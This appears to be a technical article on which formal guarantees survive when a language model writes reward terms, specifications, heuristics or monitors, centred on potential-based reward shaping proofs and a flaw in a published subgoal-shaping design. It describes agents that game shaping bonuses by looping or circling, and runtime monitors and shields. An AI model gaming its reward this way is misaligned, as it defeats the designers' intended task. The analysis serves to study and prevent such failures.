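# Which formal guarantees survive when a language model writes part of a verified objective

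## Background: four kinds of guarantee and the places where an LLM-written part can enter

A verified objective is a goal for an automated decision system, together with its constraints and solver, for which someone has proved a property of the resulting behaviour. The property might be that an extra reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, that an average cost stays under a limit, that a dangerous state never occurs, or that a plan has a cost of at most a known multiple of the minimum. Such proofs come from reinforcement learning, control theory, formal verification and automated planning, and many predate the large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. Engineers now use LLMs to supply some of the parts these proofs concern, such as a reward function in Python, a safety rule in logic, an estimate of the distance to a goal, or a simulator. Any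 part that an LLM supplies is an LLM-written term, and a verified objective that includes one is an amended objective. Whether the old proof still covers the amended objective depends on what the proof assumes about the new part.

### Rewards, returns and policies

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a probability P(s' | s, a) of landing in state s' after action a in state s, a reward R for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action, or a distribution over actions, from what the agent has observed. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards,

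r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and J(π) is the expected return of policy π. An optimal policy makes J as large as possible. Reinforcement learning covers the methods that search for such a policy from experience, typically without advance knowledge of P.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) illustrates these terms with a column of five cells. The top and bottom cells end the run. From the three cells between them, the agent can move up or down, and it earns 1 for entering the bottom cell and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 1 from the lowest inner cell, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the upper one, so the optimal policy is to always move down. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so both directions are equally good from the middle cell. They are also equally good with γ = 1, because delay doesn't reduce the reward's value and the agent can still reach the bottom cell after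 moving up.

### Four guarantees

Let the top cell of the column be a pit. The same toy world can then carry all four guarantees.

Policy invariance concerns a change to the reward. Somebody adds a term F to the task reward R, usually because R arrives too rarely to learn from. As Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the agent then trains on R + F while its designers still judge it on R alone. Writing J(π; R) for the expected return under reward R, the guarantee is

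{π that maximise J(π; R + F)} = {π that maximise J(π; R)}.

Policy invariance fails easily. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for entering the middle cell, to draw the agent down from the top. An agent in the lowest inner cell can finish and earn 1, or it can step back and forth between that cell and the middle one, collecting the bonus every second move. Looping has a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), about 2.63, and is the better option for any bonus above 0.19. Murphy describes the same problem in a soccer agent that earns a reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that added terms of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where the potential Φ scores states, cannot have this effect. The failure is easy to miss on a training curve that plots R + F, where the looping agent scores well, and only measuring R separately reveals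 it.

A cost budget is a limit on an average. The model behind it is the constrained MDP (CMDP), an ordinary MDP in which each step also has a cost c, and the policy must satisfy

E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ B

for a budget B. There may be several costs, each with a limit of its own, as in the formulation in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025). If moves in the column sometimes slip, falling into the pit costs 1, and B is 0.05 with no discounting, then a policy that ends in the pit in one run out of twenty is within budget. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) has an industrial version: a controller pays a high cost whenever a process exceeds its maximum temperature, and the CMDP keeps the expected cost below a threshold over many episodes without forbidding any particular overheating. Engineers who need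 more have to add something. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a limit on each single step, c ≤ τ, with τ recalculated from the budget and time that remain. One bad run is no proof that a policy has broken its budget, and one good run is no proof that it has kept it. An auditor needs a large sample.

A safety guarantee leaves averages behind. It has the form

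for every run w that the system can produce, w satisfies φ,

where φ is a specification, a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. "Never enter the pit" is an example, and a single fall refutes the guarantee however many runs went well before it. Authors often write φ in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements such as "always" and "eventually" about sequences of states.

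The fourth guarantee bounds how far a result can lie from the best one. For a plan it reads

cost(plan) ≤ w · C*,

where C* is the cost of the cheapest plan and w is a number no smaller than 1. At w = 1 the plan is optimal. From the upper inner cell the cheapest route to the goal takes three moves, and a guarantee with w = 2 would also admit a five-move route with one detour. For policies the usual version is V^π(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε, where V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under π, V*(s) is the best achievable, and ε is the permitted loss. Breaches of this guarantee are probably the hardest of the four to notice. A plan that costs three times too much still reaches its goal, and nobody can compute the ratio without knowing C*, which is what the planner was supposed to save them from finding.

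### Safety and liveness

The term "safety property" has a narrower technical meaning than "something to do with safety". Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls a property φ of infinite runs a safety property if every run that violates φ has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy φ. Such a violation therefore cannot be remedied (*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, 2015). A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen, and by definition every finite run can be continued into one that satisfies the property.

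The looping agent in the column satisfies "never enter the pit" on every run but violates "eventually reach the goal". An observer who sees only its moves can never prove that violation, because the agent is always one or two moves from reaching the goal.

For the same reason, many liveness properties cannot be settled by observation at run time. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) points out that most of them may have no finite run that would confirm or refute them. How much observation can settle varies by property, and Bollig tabulates this for several formulas. A finite run can refute "always p" but never confirm it. It can confirm "eventually p", since one occurrence of p is enough, but never refute it. It can neither confirm nor refute "infinitely often p".

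Two things reduce this difficulty in practice. A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, since "reach the goal within ten moves" fails at a definite point. And if the run is finite, as an agent's plan is, we can tell by the end of the plan whether an "eventually" requirement was met.

### Shields, monitors and planners

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), engineers compute a shield from a formal specification and a symbolic model of the environment, typically an MDP or a game with several players and random events. In the simplest case, the computation starts from the forbidden states and works backwards through the model, marking each state from which the agent cannot be sure of avoiding them. The shield then blocks any action that might lead into a marked state. In the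 column without slips, it would block only the move up from the upper inner cell.

A shield works with any policy. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes a shield as treating the policy as a black box and intervening only where the specification would otherwise certainly fail. A shield's permissiveness is how much safe behaviour it leaves alone. This matters because a shield that refused every action would keep the agent out of the pit but also stop it from reaching the goal. Control engineers use the same device for continuous states, such as positions and speeds, and call it a safety filter. It overrides actions that would take the system out of a safe set.

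A runtime monitor checks an execution against a formal rule as it runs. Bollig's monitors read one event at a time and return true, false, or a question mark if the verdict is still undecided. A verdict of true or false is final. In the classical setting, the monitor has no model of the system and treats every continuation as possible, so it can report a fall into the pit but cannot predict one. Some monitors also stop or alter the execution, which makes them much like shields.

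With a model of the system, a monitor can reach conclusions that observation alone would never support. Bollig gives the example of a system in which every run contains exactly one of two events, a harmless event r or an error. When r occurs, the monitor can permanently declare "no error will ever happen" to be true, because the model rules out an error in any run that contains r.

Heuristic-search planners take a problem description as input, commonly written in PDDL, the standard language for stating a planning problem's objects, facts, actions, initial state and goal. The planner keeps a list of partial plans and extends them one action at a time. It chooses which to extend next using a heuristic, which estimates the remaining cost to reach the goal. A*, the best-known method, ranks partial plans by the cost so far plus that estimate. On a road map, the heuristic could be the straight-line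 distance to the destination. This heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost, because no road is shorter than the straight line.

### Seven places for an LLM-written part

Murphy sorts the uses of LLMs in reinforcement learning into four groups: processing the input, writing rewards, building world models and acting as policies. Planning and verification add more uses. An LLM-written part can enter in seven places that matter to what a proof covers.

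- The reward term. In Motif, a system for the sparse-reward computer game NetHack, an LLM compares captions of game states in pairs, and a reward model trained on its preferences either replaces the game's reward or supplements it.
- The cost or constraint. An LLM might turn "keep the reactor cool" into a cost function over temperatures, or choose the budget B.
- The proposed action. In the robot system SayCan an LLM scores descriptions of the available skills for their fit to the goal, and the system weighs each score by a learned estimate of the skill's value in the current state.
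- The search heuristic, as a piece of code that estimates the remaining cost of a plan.
- The world model. WorldCoder has an LLM write a program that predicts the next state, plans with the program, and returns failed predictions to the LLM for repair. A vision model that converts camera images into facts for a planner belongs here too, since its mistakes are mistakes about the state of the world.
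- The specification, when an LLM translates an English requirement into LTL or PDDL.
- The guard itself, when an LLM writes the code of a monitor or judges each action as it comes.

When the specification is wrong, every later step may still work perfectly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes safety work on LLM agents as a pipeline from specification through verification to enforcement, and reports that LLM translators tend to produce formulas with correct syntax and the wrong meaning. A verifier that accepts a plan against such a formula has correctly proved that the plan satisfies the formula, but not that it meets the intended requirement.

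### How LLMs came to write rewards

Of these seven, the reward term has the longest record as code that LLMs write and learners train on, and two systems from the autumn of 2023 set the pattern. L2R, a system from earlier that year, limited the LLM to filling in a template that described the desired motion and then setting the parameters of reward functions that people had already written.

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) dropped the template and had GPT-4 write a complete reward program from a one-sentence goal and a summary of the environment as Python classes. Running the code and sending error messages back to the LLM cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. After training, a person could watch videos of the resulting policy and comment in plain English. For example, the instruction to make a four-legged robot lie down did not specify its orientation,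 and a comment about which way up the torso should be was enough for the LLM to correct the reward. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the learned policies matched or beat those trained on experts' reward code.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human viewer with a search. GPT-4 read the simulator's source code and wrote 16 candidate rewards. The system trained a policy on each, measured how well the policy did the actual task, and gave the best candidate back to GPT-4 with a summary of how its components had behaved during training. Five rounds in each of five independent runs produced 400 candidates per environment. The winning rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

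Neither system restricts the form of the reward. One of the *Eureka* programs, for turning an object in a robot hand, adds 0.5 times a score for rotation to 0.3 times a score for finger distance and subtracts 0.2 times a penalty for spinning too fast. No part of it has the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), and the method does not require that form. Bahrpeyma identifies a more basic problem. Policy invariance compares R + F with R, but when a generated program replaces R, there is no sum to compare. The guarantee is therefore undefined for the new reward unless someone constructs an explicit link between it and the original task. The support for these rewards comes from measurement. *Eureka*'s measurement is a good one because the score that selects the winning reward comes from the task and not from the generated reward. However, it covers only the policies that the researchers trained and tested, not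 the optimal policies of the generated reward, which a stronger learner might find.

### What a proof ranges over

The same test applies to all four guarantees and all seven places. A guarantee survives an LLM-written part if its proof holds for every possible value of that part. If the proof assumes something about the part, the guarantee survives only where somebody checks the assumption.

Value iteration, a textbook method for solving an MDP when P is known, makes both halves of the test concrete. It starts from a guess V₀(s) of the value of each state and repeats the update

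V_{k+1}(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V_k(s') ].

Each round multiplies the largest error in the guess by at most γ. The proof requires only that the initial guess V₀ be finite, so an LLM can write it, and a poor guess will at worst add rounds. For example, with γ = 0.9 and a guess that is off by 10, the error is below 0.1 after 44 rounds.

Suppose instead that the LLM writes P and swaps the effects of "up" and "down" in the column. The updates converge just as fast to the exact optimum of the MDP they were given, but the resulting policy chooses "up" everywhere, which in the real column leads straight into the pit. The proof is still valid because it applies to whatever P is supplied. That this P describes the real column was a separate assumption. Bollig's monitor can fail in the same way. If an LLM wrote the model in which r excludes an error, and errors can in fact follow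 r, the monitor will declare the run free of errors and never revise the verdict.

Assumptions differ in how fully they can be checked. Some concern only form, and a designer can enforce them by construction. For example, if the LLM writes only Φ and fixed code computes γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the reward term has the right form whatever the LLM wrote. Others are mathematical claims about the LLM-written part, such as the claim that a heuristic never overestimates. A checker can sometimes help with these. It is a small trusted program, such as a proof kernel, solver or model checker, that accepts or rejects what the LLM wrote. The claims that a world model matches the world and that a specification matches its author's intention are harder to check, because the world and the intention are not formal objects. Tests can find mismatches, but a program cannot prove that none remain.

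An amended objective that fails the test may still behave well. A heuristic that overestimates can still lead to the cheapest plan, and an arbitrary bonus can leave the optimal policy unchanged, as a bonus of 0.1 for entering the middle cell does in the column. But a designer who relies on this has to establish it again whenever the LLM rewrites the term, because it depends on the particular numbers.

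## Theorems on added reward terms: when the best policy stays the same

With one kind of added term, a designer doesn't have to redo the arithmetic whenever the LLM changes a number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward of a discounted MDP leaves its set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever bounded function of the state Φ is. This is potential-based shaping. The agent receives a payment for arriving in a state with a high potential and pays a charge for leaving it.

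In the column, with γ = 0.9, let Φ be 0.5 in the middle cell and 0 elsewhere. Stepping up from the lowest inner cell to the middle one adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the reward. Stepping back subtracts 0.5 one move later, which is 0.45 when discounted to the start. The round trip therefore adds nothing, whereas with a plain bonus of 0.5, repeating it forever was worth 2.63.

An experiment with a simulated bicycle prompted the theorem. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduce this to a few states in which each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction, one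 move forward and one move back give a total reward of 1. Without discounting, the agent can repeat these two moves forever and accumulate unlimited reward without reaching the goal.

### The proof

Take any run s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the discounted shaping terms of its first T steps:

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), for t from 0 to T − 1.

Everything in between cancels. Step t contributes +γ^(t+1) Φ(s_(t+1)) for arriving in s_(t+1), and step t + 1 contributes exactly the same amount with a minus sign for leaving it. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, then γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves

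J(π; R + F) = J(π; R) − E[Φ(s₀)].

The policy does not affect where a run starts, so the shaping term shifts every policy's return by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

This goes beyond the theorem because it covers bad policies as well as optimal ones. As Klassen points out, potential-based shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies too. A policy that falls 0.02 short of the best possible return under R + F falls exactly 0.02 short under R. In practice, this may be more useful than preserving optimal policies, since learners rarely find an exact optimum.

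The proof assumes nothing about the quality of Φ, so a poor Φ affects only the speed of learning, like a poor initial guess in value iteration. Wiewiora made this comparison exact in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, by showing that a learner that receives the shaping term makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values (estimates of the return from taking a given action in a given state) come from Φ. Bahrpeyma limits the equivalence to learners that keep a separate table entry for each state and action, and that choose actions by comparing Q-values rather than by their absolute size. The link is looser with neural networks. In deep-learning experiments that Bahrpeyma cites, adding a constant to Φ measurably changed how well shaping worked, although in the idealised setting the constant shifts every return equally.

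The ideal potential is V*, the best achievable return from each state. With Φ = V*, every state has an optimal shaped value of 0, and the agent can see after a single step whether it made a mistake. For a grid in which moves succeed with probability 0.8 and each step gives a reward of −1, Klassen gives the estimate Φ(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8. When we ask an LLM for a potential, we are asking for an estimate of V* like this one.

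### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which is easy to overstate. If a designer knows nothing about the transition probabilities or the task reward, only the potential form is guaranteed to keep the best policy the same. The argument is short when the added term depends on two successive states.

Suppose an agent in state s₁ can go straight to an end state e, or go there through s₂. The added term pays F(s₁, e) on the direct route and F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, e) on the other. Let Δ be the second sum minus the first. If Δ is 0 for every choice of s₁ and s₂, we can define Φ(s) = −F(s, e) and Φ(e) = 0, and F turns out to be γΦ(s') − Φ(s) after all. So a term of any other form has some pair of states with Δ ≠ 0. Say Δ is positive. Now invent a task that pays Δ/2 for the direct route and nothing for the longer one. The direct route is better by Δ/2 in the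 task, but under R + F the longer route is better by Δ/2. (If Δ is negative, the same construction works with the signs reversed.)

The converse therefore implies that every other term is harmful in some environment, but not necessarily in the one at hand. The bonus of 0.1 in the column, for example, is harmless. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that any non-trivial environment has harmless terms outside the potential form. But showing that a given term is one of them requires facts about P and R that the designer of a learning system often lacks.

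### Side conditions, and what an LLM does to them

The cancellation needs a bounded Φ, a suitable treatment of the last state, and consistent bookkeeping when Φ changes.

Fixed code can easily enforce boundedness by clamping each score to the range from 0 to 1, but the clamp has to act on Φ, not on F. Suppose that Φ rises by 0.1 on each of five steps around a loop and then falls by 0.5 on the sixth, and that the code clips each shaping reward to between −0.1 and 0.1. Ignoring discounting, each lap then adds 0.5 on the rises and subtracts only 0.1 on the fall. Clipping rewards is a common way to stabilise training, so this could easily happen even when the potential is sound.

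When a task ends after N steps, the sum of the added rewards includes γ^N Φ(s_N), which depends on where the agent chose to finish and can therefore change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a state with potential 0, the shaped reward is 1000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. The agent therefore prefers the end state with no original reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

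Grześ had earlier proposed setting the final shaping reward to zero, but the same imbalance can then arise between the states just before the end. Instead, the potential of the final state should be zero, Φ(s_N) = 0, and the final shaping reward should be computed as usual, so that it takes back whatever the agent gained by moving to states of higher potential. If a step limit cuts off a run, the state it has reached counts as final and has zero potential in that run, though it can have its ordinary potential in others. When several agents learn together, the corresponding theorem guarantees that shaping preserves their Nash equilibria (combinations of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone), but Grześ shows that a nonzero final potential can create new ones.

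An LLM that scores how close the agent is to finishing will usually break this condition, because it should give its highest score at the goal and may give nearly as high a score to a run that timed out next to it. Code can fix this without calling the LLM, because the environment reports when a run has ended.

Bookkeeping becomes an issue when Φ changes during a run. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that invariance survives if each state carries one potential, the one in force when the agent is there:

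F_t = γΦ_(t+1)(s_(t+1)) − Φ_t(s_t).

The sum then telescopes to −Φ₀(s₀) plus the usual tail. It does not if the code uses the version current at step t on both sides. The arrival payment for s_(t+1) then uses Φ_t and the departure charge uses Φ_(t+1), and each change leaves a residue of

γ^(t+1) [Φ_t(s_(t+1)) − Φ_(t+1)(s_(t+1))].

This residue generally depends on which state the agent is in when the new version replaces the old one. It would be the same for every policy still running if the replacement happened at a fixed moment and the new version scored every state 0.1 higher than the old one.

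Many learners also store past steps and train on them again later, which can mismatch the indices again. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways to recompute a stored step's scores. Recomputing only the arrival score with a newer potential breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both scores with the current potential gives a valid shaping term that changes at every revision, so the learner faces a series of different problems with the same optimal policies. The theorem does not cover how well a neural network learns while its targets change.

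### Noisy and re-prompted scores

An LLM may score the same state differently on two occasions. Whether this matters depends on how the code calls it.

Suppose the code queries the language model for a state's score once, when the agent arrives, and stores the answer. It adds the stored score to the reward on arrival and subtracts the same score on departure. The two terms cancel in every run, however erratic the scores are. Only the starting state's score remains in the sum, so the guarantee that the best policy stays the same holds in full.

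If the code instead calls the LLM once to score a state on arrival and again on departure, each visit at time t adds γ^t (arrival score − departure score) to the return. With the same prompt and settings, both scores have the same average for that state, so these differences average to zero. The expected shaping term is then an ordinary potential-based term whose potential is the LLM's average score. Policy invariance concerns expected returns, so it still holds, although the extra noise probably slows learning.

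The trouble starts with a systematic difference between the two calls. The arrival prompt might mention the action that the agent has just taken, for example, while the departure prompt describes only the state. Suppose that in the column this makes arrival scores 0.12 higher than departure scores in every inner cell. An agent in the lowest inner cell can finish at once and earn 1. If it steps back and forth forever instead, it collects

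0.12 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 0.12 × 9 = 1.08,

and never finishes. The gap only has to exceed 1/9 for this to happen and, as with the plain bonus, only R reveals it.

Changing the prompt or model version between runs does not change the optimal policies, since the theorem applies to each run with its own Φ. A change in the middle of a run is also safe under Devlin and Kudenko's indexing, provided that, for each visit to a state, the code uses the same version to score the state when the agent arrives and when it leaves.

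If the code substitutes a fixed score when the LLM returns something unreadable, Φ is still a function of the state. But skipping the shaping reward for that step removes one term from the sum, so the neighbouring terms no longer cancel.

### Advice that is not a potential

Saying which actions are good is often more natural than scoring states. For example, "reward moves to the right" is advice about actions, and it usually can't be derived from a potential function. Dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), a method published in 2015, was supposed to turn advice given as any bounded reward function into a potential automatically and keep the optimal policy, but a later paper co-written by one of its inventors refuted this.

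DPBA needs a potential that depends on actions as well as states. For such potentials there was already a known complication. The sum telescopes to −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action the agent is choosing, so the learned Q-values are off by a different amount for each action:

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

To recover the right choice, the agent must add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions.

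DPBA learns Φ while the agent learns its task. It treats the negative of the advice as a reward and estimates the long-run value of that reward, using the same kind of update as the agent's own learning. Once Φ converges, it satisfies Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s', a')]. Rearranging gives an expected shaping reward of γ E[Φ(s', a')] − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a), which is the intended result. DPBA's inventors argued that the correction to add back was the initial potential Φ₀, so if Φ₀ was zero everywhere, the agent could pick the action with the highest shaped Q-value.

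That conclusion should have looked suspicious, because an agent that receives arbitrary advice as a reward is training on R plus an arbitrary reward, the situation potentials were meant to prevent. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the time index. The sum that starts at time t leaves −Φ_t(s, a), the negative of the potential at that time, which is −Φ₀ only for the first action.

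A test on a 2 × 2 grid confirmed this. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, γ was 0.3, and the adviser gave a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. Averaged over 50 runs, a learner without advice found the shortest route, but the DPBA learner did not. Raising the initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 made no difference. The problem did not show up in the 2015 experiments because their advice was good. On a 20 × 20 grid with the goal at the bottom right, for example, the adviser rewarded moves right and down. When advice rewards actions that are already best for the task, a test can show faster learning but not whether advice leaves the best policy unchanged.

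Adding back Φ_t instead of Φ₀ restored the optimal policy under bad advice, but it also removed the benefit of good advice, and the corrected learner was slower than one with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to a time lag. With positive advice, Φ starts at zero and becomes steadily more negative, so the agent's current correction is larger than the potential that shaped its earlier rewards. This larger correction pushes the agent away from the recommended actions.

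Their own method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns ordinary Q-values for R and separately learns Φ from the advice. When it acts greedily, it picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a), where ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 by a fixed amount per episode. Once ξ reaches 0, the advice has no influence, so the usual convergence results for the unshaped task apply. PIES coped with bad advice on the small grid and learned faster with good advice on the two larger tasks. However, choosing the schedule required some knowledge of the adviser. On the small grid, the best settings brought ξ to 0 after about 5 episodes for bad advice and about 50 for good advice. A designer who gets a reward function from an LLM may not know whether it is good or bad advice.

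### Terms that depend on history or on actions

Some rewards depend on more than the last transition. Under intrinsic motivation, an agent earns extra reward for novelty or surprise, which depends on everything it has seen before. In a well-known failure, an agent rewarded for surprise in a maze can stay in front of a screen that shows random images. An LLM that scores the whole transcript of a run so far produces the same mathematical type of reward.

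*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) generalised the theorem to cover these terms. For an episode that ends at step N, shaping adds γ^(N−t) Φ_N − Φ_t to the return from step t onwards. Optimal policies stay optimal if the expected value of this amount does not depend on the action at step t. Grześ's condition is the special case in which Φ_N is zero and Φ_t ignores the action. Φ_N and Φ_t may also both depend on the action, provided that the dependence cancels in the expected value.

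The first method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), adds the extra reward as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts all of it, adjusted for discounting. Generalised reward matching (GRM) spreads the subtractions over the episode. They must cancel each extra reward exactly once in total, and none may come before the reward it cancels. Both methods require the extra reward at each step to be independent of later actions. An LLM's scores meet this requirement if it gives them after each step, from the transcript up to that point, but not if it reads a finished run and then distributes credit over the earlier steps.

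The theorem doesn't show how large the penalties that cancel earlier bonuses can become. A penalty applied k steps after a bonus must be 1/γ^k times as large to cancel it. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a bonus of 0.01 on the first step requires a penalty of about 229 on the last. Forbes, Wang and colleagues saw this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare, using random network distillation (RND) for the novelty bonus. They ran each variant only once. PBIM never earned any game points. GRM worked best with a delay of one step but still scored significantly below the unmodified bonus. PIES began well, then declined as its schedule removed the bonus. All three methods preserve the optimal policy in theory, but the agent never came close to learning it.

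In 2025, Forbes and colleagues proposed an alternative called action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS). It keeps two running estimates of value, one for the task reward and one for the extra reward. If an action's estimated task value is below the current policy's average but the extra reward would make the action attractive overall, ADOPS lowers the extra reward until it no longer does. If the estimated task value is at least average and the extra reward would make the action look worse, ADOPS raises the extra reward. Otherwise it changes nothing. ADOPS does not need to subtract the extra reward later, and that reward may depend on anything.

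In Montezuma's Revenge, all versions of ADOPS did better than PIES, GRM and PBIM. A version that phased in the corrections also did better than the unmodified bonus (p = 0.038, 20 runs each).

The proof applies to any extra reward, including one that an LLM wrote, but it assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that the learner converges only to policies that can't be improved by changing a single action. These assumptions are much harder to guarantee than the form of a reward term, because nobody can ensure by construction that a neural network estimates the value of every action correctly.

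### A progress score for the current subgoal

The most direct attempt so far to apply the 1999 theorem to an LLM's scores is by Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*. In their design an LLM splits a task into at most 12 subgoals, such as fetching a key. A separate test decides when the current subgoal g is complete and moves the agent on to the next one. The LLM also rates, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing g. Multiplying this rating by a constant c gives the potential Φ(s, g), and the shaping term is

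F = γΦ(s', g) − Φ(s, g).

They state that, for any bounded Φ, every optimal policy of the shaped problem is also optimal for the original task. They support this with the telescoping argument and add that the rule for switching subgoals "does not affect the potential-invariance argument".

It does, because g is the same on both sides of the formula. At a switch, the agent arrives in s_(t+1) under the old subgoal g_t and leaves it under the new one, g_(t+1). The arrival payment and the departure charge are then scores for different subgoals, and each switch leaves

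γ^(t+1) [Φ(s_(t+1), g_t) − Φ(s_(t+1), g_(t+1))].

This is the same residue that a potential leaves when it changes in the middle of a run, and it is likely to be large. When the subgoal switches, the agent has just completed the old subgoal, so the rating for that subgoal should be near 1. It has usually not begun the new one, so the new rating should be near 0. In effect, the agent receives a bonus of almost c for each completed subgoal, and the policy can influence how many it completes and when.

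The optimal policy can change even in a task with only two routes. Let γ = 0.9. On the direct route, the agent reaches the end of the task in one step and earns 1. On the detour, it first enters a state X, which completes the current subgoal, then reaches the end on the second step and earns 1. Let Φ(X, old subgoal) = c, and let all other potentials be 0, including those at the end.

| Route and shaping rule | First step | Second step, discounted | Shaped return | Task return |
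|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Detour, old subgoal on both sides | 0.9c | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9c | 0.9 |
| Detour, new subgoal on arrival | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Under the published rule, the detour has the higher value when 0.9 + 0.9c exceeds 1, or c exceeds 1/9. With c = 1, the natural choice for a score between 0 and 1, the detour has a value of 1.8, compared with 1 for the alternative.

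The repair is to use the new subgoal on arrival:

F = γΦ(s', g') − Φ(s, g).

If the new subgoal has a score d at X instead of 0, the first step now adds 0.9d and the second subtracts d, which is 0.9d after discounting, so the two still cancel. The pair (s, g) takes the place of the state in the original theorem. Bahrpeyma likewise classifies potentials that depend on the current step of a plan as fixed potentials over an enlarged state. The 1999 experiments set a precedent with an agent that had to collect numbered flags in order. As Klassen describes it, the state included the flags collected so far and the potential depended on their number, so the term added on arrival already reflected the new count.

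The published algorithm computes the shaped reward before it checks whether the subgoal is complete. The repair is to move that one line after the check. The same holds for replanning, which the algorithm triggers at regular intervals or when a subgoal takes too long. Each replan can replace g and leave another residue. Because replanning can supply new subgoals indefinitely, the length of the first plan does not necessarily limit the number of bonuses in a long run.

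Neither of the paper's two tests could have revealed the problem. The first is a numerical check that compares all four deterministic policies under four different potentials in a three-state example. The best policy is the same each time, but the example has no subgoals to switch between. The second is a training run in a small grid world where the agent must unlock a door. Hounwanou and colleagues switched shaping off (c = 0) for this run because calling the LLM at every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. The agent also never completed a subgoal, because the LLM's wording didn't match the phrases the completion test looked for, so there would have been no completion bonus to observe even with shaping on.

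The three-state check also shows that the potential at the end state was not zero. With Φ = 1 everywhere, the paper gives the best shaped value as 0.71, which is 0.9 + 0.81 − 1. The 0.81 is the end state's potential discounted over two steps. If that potential were zero, the value would be −0.1. The four potentials in the check leave the best policy unchanged, but others can change it. The agent in this problem can move forward twice and receive a reward of 1 on the second move, for a return of 0.9, or stay where it is with a reward of −0.1 per step, for a return of −1. A potential of −5 at the end state adds −4.05 to the first return and nothing to the second. Leaving out the starting term, which is the same for both, the totals are −3.15 and −1, so the best shaped policy is never to finish. A rating between 0 and 1 can't be that low, but the proposition is about any bounded Φ. In tasks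 with several ways to end, positive ratings can also change which policy is best, as Grześ described.

The paper's central claim is correct under three conditions, none of which requires a better LLM: the new subgoal is used on arrival, the potential is zero at the end, and one stored score is used per visit. Under these conditions, the LLM's ratings can be arbitrarily wrong without changing which policies are optimal.

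### Terms of no special form

If a reward program like those from *Eureka* supplements the task reward and is small, some guarantee remains. Suppose that F is between −ε and ε at every step. For any policy, the added payments sum to at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

in either direction. Let π* be optimal for R, and let π' be optimal for R + F. Replacing R by R + F changes the return of each policy by at most ε/(1 − γ), and π' is at least as good as π* under R + F. Therefore

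J(π*; R) ≤ J(π*; R + F) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ J(π'; R + F) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ J(π'; R) + 2ε/(1 − γ).

The agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in task return. If the learned policy's shaped return is δ below the optimum, the bound increases by δ.

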